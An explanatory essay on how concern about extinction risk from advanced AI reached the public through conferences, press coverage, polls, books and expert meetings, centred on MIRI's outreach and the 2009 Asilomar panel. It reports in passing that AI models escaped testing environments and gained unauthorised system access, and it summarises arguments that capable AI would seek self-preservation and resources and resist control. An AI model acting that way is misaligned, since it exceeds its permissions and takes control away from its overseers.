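# Conferences, the press and public opinion on advanced AI

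## How a specialist question reaches the public: terms and main events

In the early 2000s, small groups of researchers and enthusiasts argued among themselves about whether machines could come to exceed human intelligence and whether such machines would endanger humanity. Newspapers, pollsters and legislators now deal with these questions too. Writers on the subject use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. "Extinction risk from AI" is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and many authors call this "existential risk".

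The worry is roughly that an AI system may end up with goals its engineers did not intend, because they train it rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. If such a system could also plan, persuade and break into computers better than any person, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Critics dispute each step, and specialists disagree widely about the odds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates.

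The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the technology's development, but he grew concerned about what the technology might do. By 2005 the institute had turned to the risks, which most scientists in the field ignored at the time.

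People also disagree about whether publicity helps. Some want voters to hear the case for alarm directly, while others want experts to settle the matter before the press covers it. A third group argues that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Still others think the alarm is overstated and distrust the people who fund it.

### Four routes out of specialist circles

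An open conference sells or gives seats to the public and admits reporters. The organisers choose the speakers, and the speakers decide what to say in their talks, but neither group controls the press coverage. MIRI, which ran the Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, had this problem from the start. The San Francisco Chronicle described the first summit as a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology.

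A closed meeting admits only invited people and no reporters, so participants can try out an argument or concede a point without it appearing in the press. These meetings often produce a joint statement, a short public text with many signatures. The drafters control its wording and have a reason to keep it short, since each added clause could give someone grounds for refusing to sign. A joint statement can also circulate without a meeting. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

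That sentence was repeated with unusually little change. Kestin and Soares note that pollsters put it unchanged to American voters in July 2023, and that a student association put it to Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The drafters had in effect written a survey question, but they could not control the headlines or what readers thought a "global priority" required of anyone.

When a journalist reports a story, the reporter and the editor decide whether it runs, how long it is, where it appears and whom to call for a second opinion. A source chooses what to tell them but not which remarks they print. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw put the share of available material that a newspaper uses on an ordinary day at about 15 percent. News agencies spread one reporter's choices further, because many outlets print the same agency copy.

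The remaining route is a public warning from an insider. An employee or former employee of an AI company publishes under their own name, without needing the agreement of an organiser, co-signatory or editor. Jacob Coxon did this on the social platform X in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic over what he described as a reckless race to superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. He did not answer the agency's messages, so its reporter relied on what he had written. But he could not control what others published alongside his words. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. The Associated Press also included the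 sceptics' view that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

### Agenda-setting, framing and salience

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested the idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Between 18 September and 6 October, their interviewers questioned 100 registered voters who had not yet settled on a candidate. McCombs and Shaw chose undecided voters, reasoning that they would be the most open to campaign news. Each voter named the main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians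 were saying.

Meanwhile the researchers collected the campaign coverage of the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that supplied almost all the town's political news. They sorted the coverage and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories, then compared how much emphasis the news and the voters gave each main issue. The correlation was .967 for prominent news items and .979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

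These startling numbers need qualifying. The study's tables name only five main issues, from foreign policy to civil rights, and a near-perfect match is much easier to get on five issues than on fifty. The study also compares the town as a whole with the news as a whole, so it cannot show that a voter who read more about crime came to care more about it. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove the effect, and they considered two rival explanations. The first was that voters and editors were both reacting to the same events. They replied that few people ever see a presidential candidate in person, so most voters could follow the campaign only through the media. The second was that editors were printing what their readers already cared about, which is hard to believe of Chapel Hill because five of the nine outlets were national.

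The reply about shared events is weaker for AI, because people use chatbots at home and watch their employers adopt them, and can form a view about errors or lost jobs without reading a newspaper. The 1972 reasoning still mostly holds for extinction, which nobody has experienced and people know about only second-hand.

A possible AI example of agenda-setting comes from a poll reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues, but it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other and had passed guns, climate change and abortion. Agenda-setting could explain the rise if coverage of AI grew over the same year, but so could a round of layoffs. The timing of a poll does not settle the cause either. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) rests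 on a poll that began ten days after Coxon's posts, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments. Respondents' concern might have come from either piece of news, from both, or from something at work.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress in a report, which influences how readers understand it. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research moved towards framing, from studying the prominence of issues to studying the attributes the news attaches to them. For example, two newspapers can give AI the same number of front pages while one writes about medical discovery and the other about loss of control.

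To measure such differences in AI coverage, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) uses FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they call to mind. The researchers compared how news used the groups connected with danger before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Words in the "Warning" group took a much larger share afterwards, and unexplained mentions of "AI risks" and "AI dangers" also became more common. The researchers read this as a shift towards caution and perhaps alarmism. But the change may partly reflect reporters quoting more people who issue warnings, which would add warning words whatever the reporters believe. Risk language is also a poor measure of extinction coverage, because a bare phrase like "AI risks" could refer to a biased hiring tool or to human extinction.

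Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, as distinct from what the person believes about it. Suppose a pollster asks a hospital nurse whether AI could one day wipe out humanity, and she answers that it probably could. When the pollster then asks what worries her, she lists AI tenth, after concerns such as her mother's care, the rent and staffing on her ward. Her two answers are consistent, because she can believe AI is dangerous and still worry more about the rent, which is due on Friday and which she can do something about.

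Publicity could change either of Ruth's answers without changing the other. A good article might persuade her that the danger is nearer than she had supposed, yet she might still rank AI tenth. A month of headlines might move AI up to fourth in her ranking without changing her estimate of the danger.

Many real voters resemble her. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of the sample thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These last figures are rough because of rounding, but they suggest that expecting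 extinction hardly raised a voter's chance of treating AI as a leading issue.

How much the public appears to care about AI depends heavily on the question asked. When the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,119 adults in October 2026, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, far more than Jain's 6%. Opinion may have shifted in the months between, but a question that lets people name many issues yields larger numbers than one that allows two, and 85% named the economy in the same survey. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, respondents did not have to weigh AI against other concerns, and 91% called guardrails on it important. Ruth would very likely be in that 91%, though she would not be in Jain's 6%. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports both surveys.

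### Self-selection

It is hard to tell whether a talk or an article changes minds because of self-selection, which means that the audience chose to be there. In March 2026, for example, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. In a survey by Kestin and Soares after the talk, 96% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, compared with 70% in the national poll of July 2023.

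Someone who saw only those two numbers might credit the evening with a gain of 26 points. But the same people had answered the same question before the talk, and 93% of them agreed already. So 23 of the 26 points had walked in through the door. (Some of that gap may also reflect the years between the two surveys.)

Asking people before and after removes the worst of the error but leaves other problems. The two authors acknowledge that attendees who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to give the answer the speaker hopes for. Of the roughly 180 people who came, only 89 completed both surveys in a form the researchers could match, and those 89 may have been the keenest. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who answered the questions twice without attending, which would have shown how much answers change when people are asked the same thing again. Even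 if the talk did change attendees' views, people who would never have gone might find the same argument more or less persuasive.

To test whether reading material changes people's opinions, researchers usually run a survey experiment. They randomly assign what each participant reads, so the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and prior worry. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the material caused the difference. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues. Support for related policies was higher among participants who saw AI framed as technological progress and lower among those who saw it framed as a risk.

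It matters whether a study compares readers' opinions of an article or their opinions of its subject. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used news articles about factory robots, some favourable and some unfavourable. The researchers first confirmed that participants had noticed the slant. Participants rated the favourable articles more positively, above all in the feelings the articles aroused. Because these ratings were of the articles, the researchers had to test separately whether participants thought differently about robots afterwards. An experiment also gives an article to people who might otherwise have scrolled past it, so it can measure the effect of reading the article but not who would have read it in ordinary life.

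### Main events, 2006 to September 2026

- May 2006: The Singularity Institute holds the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University.
- December 2012: The institute sells the Summit and its own name, and becomes MIRI the following month.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gathers AI researchers at a closed conference in Puerto Rico and publishes an open letter on research priorities.
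- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- January 2024: MIRI announces that it has shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
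- Summer 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic announce, about a week apart, that their models broke out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic on X.

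## The case for taking the question straight to the public

Supporters of a direct appeal argue first that no laboratory or panel of specialists may accept a risk of human extinction on everyone else's behalf. If a company builds a machine that kills everyone, the dead will include people who never used its products or voted for the government that let it proceed. The argument holds even if extinction is unlikely. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5%, and most people would want a say over a 5% chance of their own death.

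Experts also have reasons to understate their concerns in public. Many of those who understand the systems best work for the companies that build them, and the heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and kept building. Advocates outside the companies may fear losing access to officials. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI alleges that many staff at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but give a "watered-down version" in public. Outsiders cannot check this, and some of those staff may sincerely prefer the milder wording. But if the claim is even partly true, voters who wait for experts to agree in public will hear less alarm than the experts feel.

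MIRI's communications manager, who wrote the strategy, expects ordinary lawmaking to fail here. Legislators build coalitions by trading concessions, so a bill meant to prevent extinction would probably end up as a weak compromise. The manager hopes to avoid this in two ways. Policymakers might come to believe that the danger includes their own children, and voters might demand regulation, which would make elected politicians want to pass it. On this account, a worldwide halt is worth proposing even without majority support, because it helps just to bring the idea inside the Overton window, the range of proposals that respectable people are willing to discuss.

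Taking the case to the public assumes that lay people can judge it. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than expected and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". MIRI is not a neutral judge of which responses are reasonable. It also wants technical audiences, because it believes only they can hold its arguments to a high standard.

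MIRI had made a direct appeal once before, in rather different company, when it was still the Singularity Institute.

### The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2012

The institute founded the Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. The "singularity" is the supposed point at which machine intelligence advances so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity, had recently published a bestseller about it.

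The first Summit was a free one-day event on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. A Stanford teaching programme hosted it, and the sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a biotechnology company and a student transhumanist group. The organisers worked hard to attract reporters. Their press release, which Yudkowsky forwarded to a mailing list (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006), named three media contacts, including one at an outside firm, Blodgett Communications, who dealt with the business press and bloggers. The release also listed questions for nine of the speakers. Several could have served as headlines, such as the novelist Cory Doctorow's "Will our technology serve us, or control us?" The Computer History Museum held a VIP reception that evening for speakers, press and friends of the institute.

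Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, from a website that promotes life extension, quotes a blog post that counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, an attendee's account, identifies the post's writer as Kurzweil's publicist, who had an interest in reporting a full house. The seat count is believable, since a listing by michaelroyames (2006), *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, had put the seating at around 1,800. The waiting list figure rests on the publicist's word. A figure of "more than two thousand" attendees also circulates, but it would mean that a couple of hundred people had to stand.

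Later audiences were smaller. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance at the second Summit at about 600. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, written for Forbes, counted more than 800 people in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. McCabe (2010), in *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation*, announced that the 2010 event would be held in a 1,100-seat hotel ballroom. The press operation had also grown. The Singularity Institute's website (2009) offered journalists a press pass, news releases, images and logos, and offered supporters banners and a page headed "Spread the Word".

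A typical Summit had about 25 speakers, and the institute's concern with dangerous AI took up only a small part of the programme:

| Year | City | A talk on AI's dangers or on making it safe | Another talk that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Nick Bostrom, "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks" | Bill McKibben, "Being good enough" |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Eliezer Yudkowsky, "The Challenge of Friendly AI" | Jamais Cascio, "Metaverse Singularity" |
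| 2008 | San Jose | None, judging by titles | Esther Dyson, on personal genomics |
| 2009 | New York | Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Cognitive biases and giant risks" | Aubrey de Grey, "The Singularity and the Methuselarity" |
| 2010 | San Francisco | David Hanson, "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." | Ellen Heber-Katz, on a mouse that regenerates tissue |
| 2011 | New York | Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" | Dmitry Itskov, on "Immortality 2045" |
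| 2012 | San Francisco | Luke Muehlhauser, "The Singularity, Promise and Peril" | Steven Pinker, "A History of Violence" |

The seven programmes have nearly 150 entries in total. Three titles contain the word "risk" or "peril", and four more mention "friendly" or "beneficial" AI. About eight concern ageing, death or regeneration. Most of the others cover different subjects, from brain scanning and robot cars to the history of a theorem in statistics. Titles are a crude guide, since one of the more alarming talks in the series was called "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence".

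### Risk or wonder in the press

Press coverage mentioned the dangers from the start. The San Francisco Chronicle previewed the first Summit the day before it opened, in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted as *Smarter than thou?* Near the start of the article, Yudkowsky predicted that superintelligence could turn out very well if people handled it correctly and "very, very bad" if they did not. The preview can't show what the audience heard at the event. The blog posts that Fight Aging! collected afterwards focus on Kurzweil's forecasts, including the reversal of ageing and artificial blood that would let a swimmer sit at the bottom of a pool for an hour. They don't mention Bostrom's talk on existential risk, but the website chose them for readers interested in longevity. The attendee who wrote at Science and Reason came away agreeing with the cognitive scientist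 Douglas Hofstadter that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

Of the press reports on the summits, the one on the 2007 Summit came closest to what the institute wanted. Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, began by asking whether a superintelligent machine would keep people as pets or turn the whole Earth, people included, into computing material. He wrote at length about the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's blandly titled talk on self-improving AI. Omohundro argued that such a system would behave like a perfectly rational economic agent with four drives. It would use its resources efficiently and protect itself from destruction, for instance by building in redundancy. It would also try to acquire more resources, which could make it a dangerous competitor to humans, and look for new ways to satisfy its goals.

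Bailey also reported on the doubters. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world output and life expectancy had grown steadily for a century without speeding up. Another speaker, Peter Voss, thought human-level AI was almost certain within ten years, a deadline that passed in 2017. Bailey concluded that readers should hope the institute built friendly AI before anyone else built unfriendly AI. His article followed the conference programme, which had more about safety than most later ones.

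In 2009 the institute had its own researcher, Anna Salamon, give both the opening and closing talks, but the conference still failed to get its message across. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, summarised her first talk as a warning that general AI would arrive fast, if it arrived, and would be beyond human comprehension, but he found the end hurried. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, had hoped Salamon would set out the movement's first principles, but concluded that the conference "lacked an overarching message". The blogger found the talks dry and technical, while the conversation in the corridors seemed more like a spiritual movement with celebrities. Kurzweil's remarks at the end of the first day reminded the blogger of a king coming down after the play to give his judgment. Myers reported in Forbes that the crowd's favourite talk was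 about self-driving cars.

The organisers are partly to blame for this. Their July 2009 press release highlighted eight speakers and advertised talks on mind uploading, longer life and the mathematical essence of beauty. Salamon and Yudkowsky were not among those speakers. A reporter relying on that release would have had little reason to expect an argument about extinction.

Time magazine gave the subject its largest audience with a cover story by Lev Grossman, dated 21 February 2011 and headlined "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called it the most mainstream endorsement the idea had yet received. Grossman told readers that the singularity was "not a fringe idea" but a serious hypothesis, in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* reprinted with approval. He gave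 extinction one sentence. After suggesting that people might merge with computers, live longer with their help, or upload themselves as software, he wrote, "Maybe the computers will turn on humanity and annihilate us." Smith (2011), a lawyer who writes on bioethics, quoted the extract containing that sentence to mock it.

It would be unfair to accuse Time of burying the risk, since no title in the 2010 Summit's programme contains the word "risk". Life extension was the most discussed topic there after AI, according to Grossman's article, which Fight Aging!'s *In 2045, the End of Aging?* (2011) excerpted. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, combined danger and immortality in a slogan for Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*: either robots would kill you and everyone you love, or you would live forever. An editor offered both themes will probably put immortality on the cover. The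 balance was much the same in 2012, at the last Summit the institute organised. In Mic's *Human Immortality*, the data scientist Hamdan Azhar described an "aura of exuberance" and a man in his sixties who asked Kurzweil whether the two of them would make it. In the same report, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded that general AI was unlikely to suit humanity's goals by default.

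Wonder was the more common tone in most years and in the largest outlet, but the more durable ideas came from the gloomier talks. Omohundro described drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are close to what MIRI calls "convergent instrumental values". That idea is still one of the basic arguments for expecting a capable system to resist control.

### Why the institute sold the Summit

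In late 2011 Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on technology, approached the institute about buying the conference, and the sale went through a year later. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) compares the sale to the "successful exit" of a company founder. Muehlhauser had explained the decision to supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), under the phrase "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough potential researchers, but that the institute lacked the money to hire them. Most of the proceeds went into a fund to hire researchers. The institute also gave up its name, to avoid confusion with the buyer's.

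In its strategy for the following year, MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for doing less public outreach. The first was that it was unclear whether more outreach would add much. The second was that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had recently increased its outreach and a group at Cambridge was beginning to do the same, both with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. Neither reason implies that the Summit had failed, and MIRI's *2013 in Review* says the institute would have kept running it if nobody had bought it. These accounts also don't mention embarrassment about life extension, though when MIRI announced its new name in January 2013, it did report that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a "partisan"-sounding name.

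A year after the sale, the review judged public outreach more harshly. In 2013 MIRI held two events for its supporters in the San Francisco area, with about 65 and 75 people, most of them close friends of the institute. It invited several major journalists to each and got no major story. Talking to strangers about superintelligence at other people's events seemed to achieve almost nothing. According to the review, such appeals attract people interested in future technology rather than people who reason well, so listeners replied with whatever the topic brought to mind. The most common first contact among new donors and researchers was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction in which Yudkowsky teaches clear thinking and hardly mentions AI.

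That evidence is thin, since it comes from one manager asking useful newcomers how they had arrived. It also measures only recruitment. In 2013 MIRI needed mathematicians, and an organisation that needs a dozen mathematicians can reasonably ignore everybody else. If MIRI had needed voters, the number of people who became donors after a talk would have been almost irrelevant.

The university groups did well in the meantime. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reported that AI researchers who had heard the warnings were now asking what technical work they could do about them, and MIRI meant to give them an answer. But in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that MIRI's research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and in late 2021 Yudkowsky described the outlook as "incredibly grim".

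### The return to the public

MIRI changed its mind in 2023 because its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because a large audience was willing to listen after ChatGPT. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February and in March wrote an article for Time, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreement. According to MIRI, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Some of those readers were no doubt appalled, but Time, which had run a cover on immortality twelve years earlier, had now published the institute's argument on its own.

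The new strategy had critics inside MIRI. In a footnote to Bourgon's update, a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, argued that MIRI's real advantage was in research. She thought regulators and company decision-makers needed well-grounded technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from persuading the laboratories than from legislation. A reader worried in the comments that if MIRI told everyone that controlling advanced AI was extremely hard, and the next few years brought progress that looked real, people might stop believing its other warnings. The reader still thought MIRI should say what it believed, because people ought to trust it less if it proved wrong about the difficulty.

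MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 shows how far it had moved from the Summit's mixed programme. MIRI wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, it asked governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decided to. Advisers had urged the staff to be more diplomatic and save their credibility, but the staff refused, wanting "to shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. They thought that other groups already filled the moderate role, that audiences were numb to political manoeuvring, and that only the full message could motivate such drastic measures.

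The plan pairs what MIRI calls "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, with "rock" content that lasts for years. Someone hears a spokesperson on a talk show, looks up a book or a website, and then follows MIRI for reminders. The team thought almost every stage needed work. It chose to start with the lasting material, as the foundation for the rest, and was considering a short book for general readers. It decided against organising protests or building frightening demonstrations. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, and hoped to find other spokespeople.

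Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, found it suspicious that the blunt and moderate camps in the quarrel over tone each insist they are only being honest while also thinking their own style is better public relations. MIRI had no measurements to settle the matter. In its strategy, it acknowledges that the effect of different channels is hard to measure and gives this as the reason for trying all of them.

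### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone everywhere will die, and that governments can still prevent this. It reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, according to MIRI's year-end appeal (2025), which doesn't give the number of copies sold. A book's rank depends on what else sold that week, and advance orders count towards the opening week. Before publication, a MIRI employee had asked readers of an effective altruism forum to order early, in *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some of the early sales may therefore have been to people who already agreed with the book.

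To publicize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its two authors appeared on CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, and on podcasts including The Ezra Klein Show and the science presenter Hank Green's, according to MIRI's newsletter (2025). MIRI says these appearances drew millions of views. The New Yorker and the Guardian both listed the book among the best of the year, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. MIRI calls journalists' reactions "often polarized", with some declaring the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

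The endorsers were an unusual mix, including former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, actress Whoopi Goldberg, former Donald Trump strategist Steve Bannon, a retired three-star general and several former directors at the White House National Security Council. Because authors and publishers leave out refusals, the list cannot show what informed readers in general thought. It does suggest that neither American party had yet claimed the issue in 2025, which matters to a campaign that needs legislators from both.

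The financial results were weaker. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from sales, though it had never expected a profit. That winter it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million that a grant-maker had promised to match. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the matching money. Even if the match came on top, the total was little more than half the target. An audience of millions had produced few donors, but MIRI had also changed its purpose, and it had been unsure beforehand how many of its old funders would pay for publicity.

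MIRI's staff reported that strangers and friends knew more about the danger than before the book, and that members of Congress had told them the book affected their thinking. In the same appeal, they said it was too early to assess the impact with confidence and listed an opening for someone to measure which arguments work. By then the institute had been addressing the public, on and off, for almost twenty years. In March 2026, one of its audiences was surveyed when Soares spoke at Harvard.

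### Guilt by association

Readers may judge an argument by its associations, and the Summit's associations could put them off. John Horgan, a science journalist who debated Kurzweil there in 2008, later called it "a revival meeting for the faithful" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. A reader of The New Atlantis compared the singularity to the Rapture, the ascent to heaven that some Christians expect. After reading the Time cover story, Smith called the movement a replacement for religion with good public relations. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. MIRI most needed to convince people like Rabkin, and a conference with "Immortality 2045" on the programme was unlikely to persuade them.

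But the Summit also brought in academics whom a more cautious organisation might never have met. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke in 2009, and MIRI credits his two later papers with introducing the subject to mainstream philosophers. The physicist Max Tegmark spoke in 2011. In 2025 he called Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the most important book of the decade, and the book's campaign website displays his praise. The Summit also put founders of AI companies in touch with investors. Still, respectability did not come automatically. Carl Zimmer, who covered the 2009 meeting for Scientific American, felt he had to assure his readers that Chalmers "was not, in fact, insane".

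Some enthusiasts thought that sounding extreme was an advantage. After the first Summit, the writer at Fight Aging! argued that a movement should choose the most outrageous position it can defend and "stick a flag in the ground", because this makes milder positions look reasonable. MIRI's later talk of shattering the Overton window rests on a similar hope. Even if the theory is right, it works badly for a conference with twenty-five speakers, because the audience may remember another speaker's claims about eternal life instead of the warning about AI.

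The objection therefore applies more to sharing a stage than to appealing directly to the public. Writers can leave ageing mice out of a book, even if they cannot choose its reviewers. Soares and Yudkowsky have not given up all the older ideas, however. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 update, both believe that people should stop trying to make superintelligence safe with humanity's present abilities. They think humanity should first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

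## The case for settling it among experts first

Advocates of restraint would have approached Ariel Rabkin's colleagues at Berkeley, the computer scientists who never mentioned the singularity, before going to reporters. They think the people who build AI should first work out how serious the danger is, so that voters have a clearer basis for their views than a dispute. Few of them want to exclude the public permanently.

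AI researchers will have to design safer systems if the danger is real, and legislators will ask them whether it is. A campaign that wins over the public but makes researchers hostile could therefore do more harm than good. Early publicity can easily turn researchers against the cause. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a 2015 talk, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman recalled that in 2008 and 2009 the warnings came from outside the field and struck AI researchers as too alarmist. Doctoral students can study how to verify complicated software without risking their careers, but the subject is harder to explain at a job interview once newspapers have illustrated it with a picture of the Terminator.

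Publicity also makes people take sides early, and changing sides in print is embarrassing. By 2018 the dispute over AI's future had become a celebrity feud, and Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that it had spread across the technology industry.

If respected scientists agree, a reporter can cover the agreement without judging the argument. The Future of Life Institute, which has organised most meetings of this kind, makes a similar case on its page about the *Asilomar AI Principles*, describing invitation-only conferences as a way to improve experts' common understanding.

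### Asilomar, 2009

The first of these meetings was partly a reply to the publicity around the singularity. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned a panel on AI's long-term future and chaired it with Selman. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, which charged the panel with addressing the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. He told a reporter that some technologists' ideas reminded him of the Rapture, and that his field would have to respond to them sooner or later.

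AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panellists, nearly all of them computer scientists and none from the Singularity Institute. Nineteen met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz and Selman (2009) write in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they chose it mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the association with 1975, when molecular biologists met there during a moratorium on some genetic experiments and agreed guidelines that let the work continue. But the biologists admitted journalists, who promised to hold their stories until the meeting ended, whereas the AI panel met in private.

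The panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and of any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on nearer-term problems, such as privacy, legal liability and criminals' use of AI. It also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

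Panellists presented their conclusions to fellow scientists at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July. Ten days later, The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), whose headline was close to the opposite of what the panel had concluded. Readers learned in the sixth paragraph that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence. The organisers had left themselves vulnerable to such coverage by not publishing their interim report until August. A computer scientist who knew several of the panellists complained in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009), that the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

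The same blogger had talked to one of the panellists, David McAllester, who thought computers might outthink people within a couple of decades and certainly would eventually. The interim report described the panel as "overall skeptical", which was presumably accurate, but its readers would not have guessed that any panellist held McAllester's view.

Another panellist, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic and left wanting to speak out more, especially about the collection of personal data. Private discussion is supposed to make such changes easier. The newspaper also interviewed Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting. He warned scientists to engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. Berg's advice supports experts speaking first, but it also implies that they have limited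 time to reach agreement among themselves.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

In his 2015 slides, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds in the five years since the panel's reassurance, mainly because machine perception had started to work. He gave the talk at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that the Future of Life Institute held from 2 to 5 January that year, less than a year after the institute was founded.

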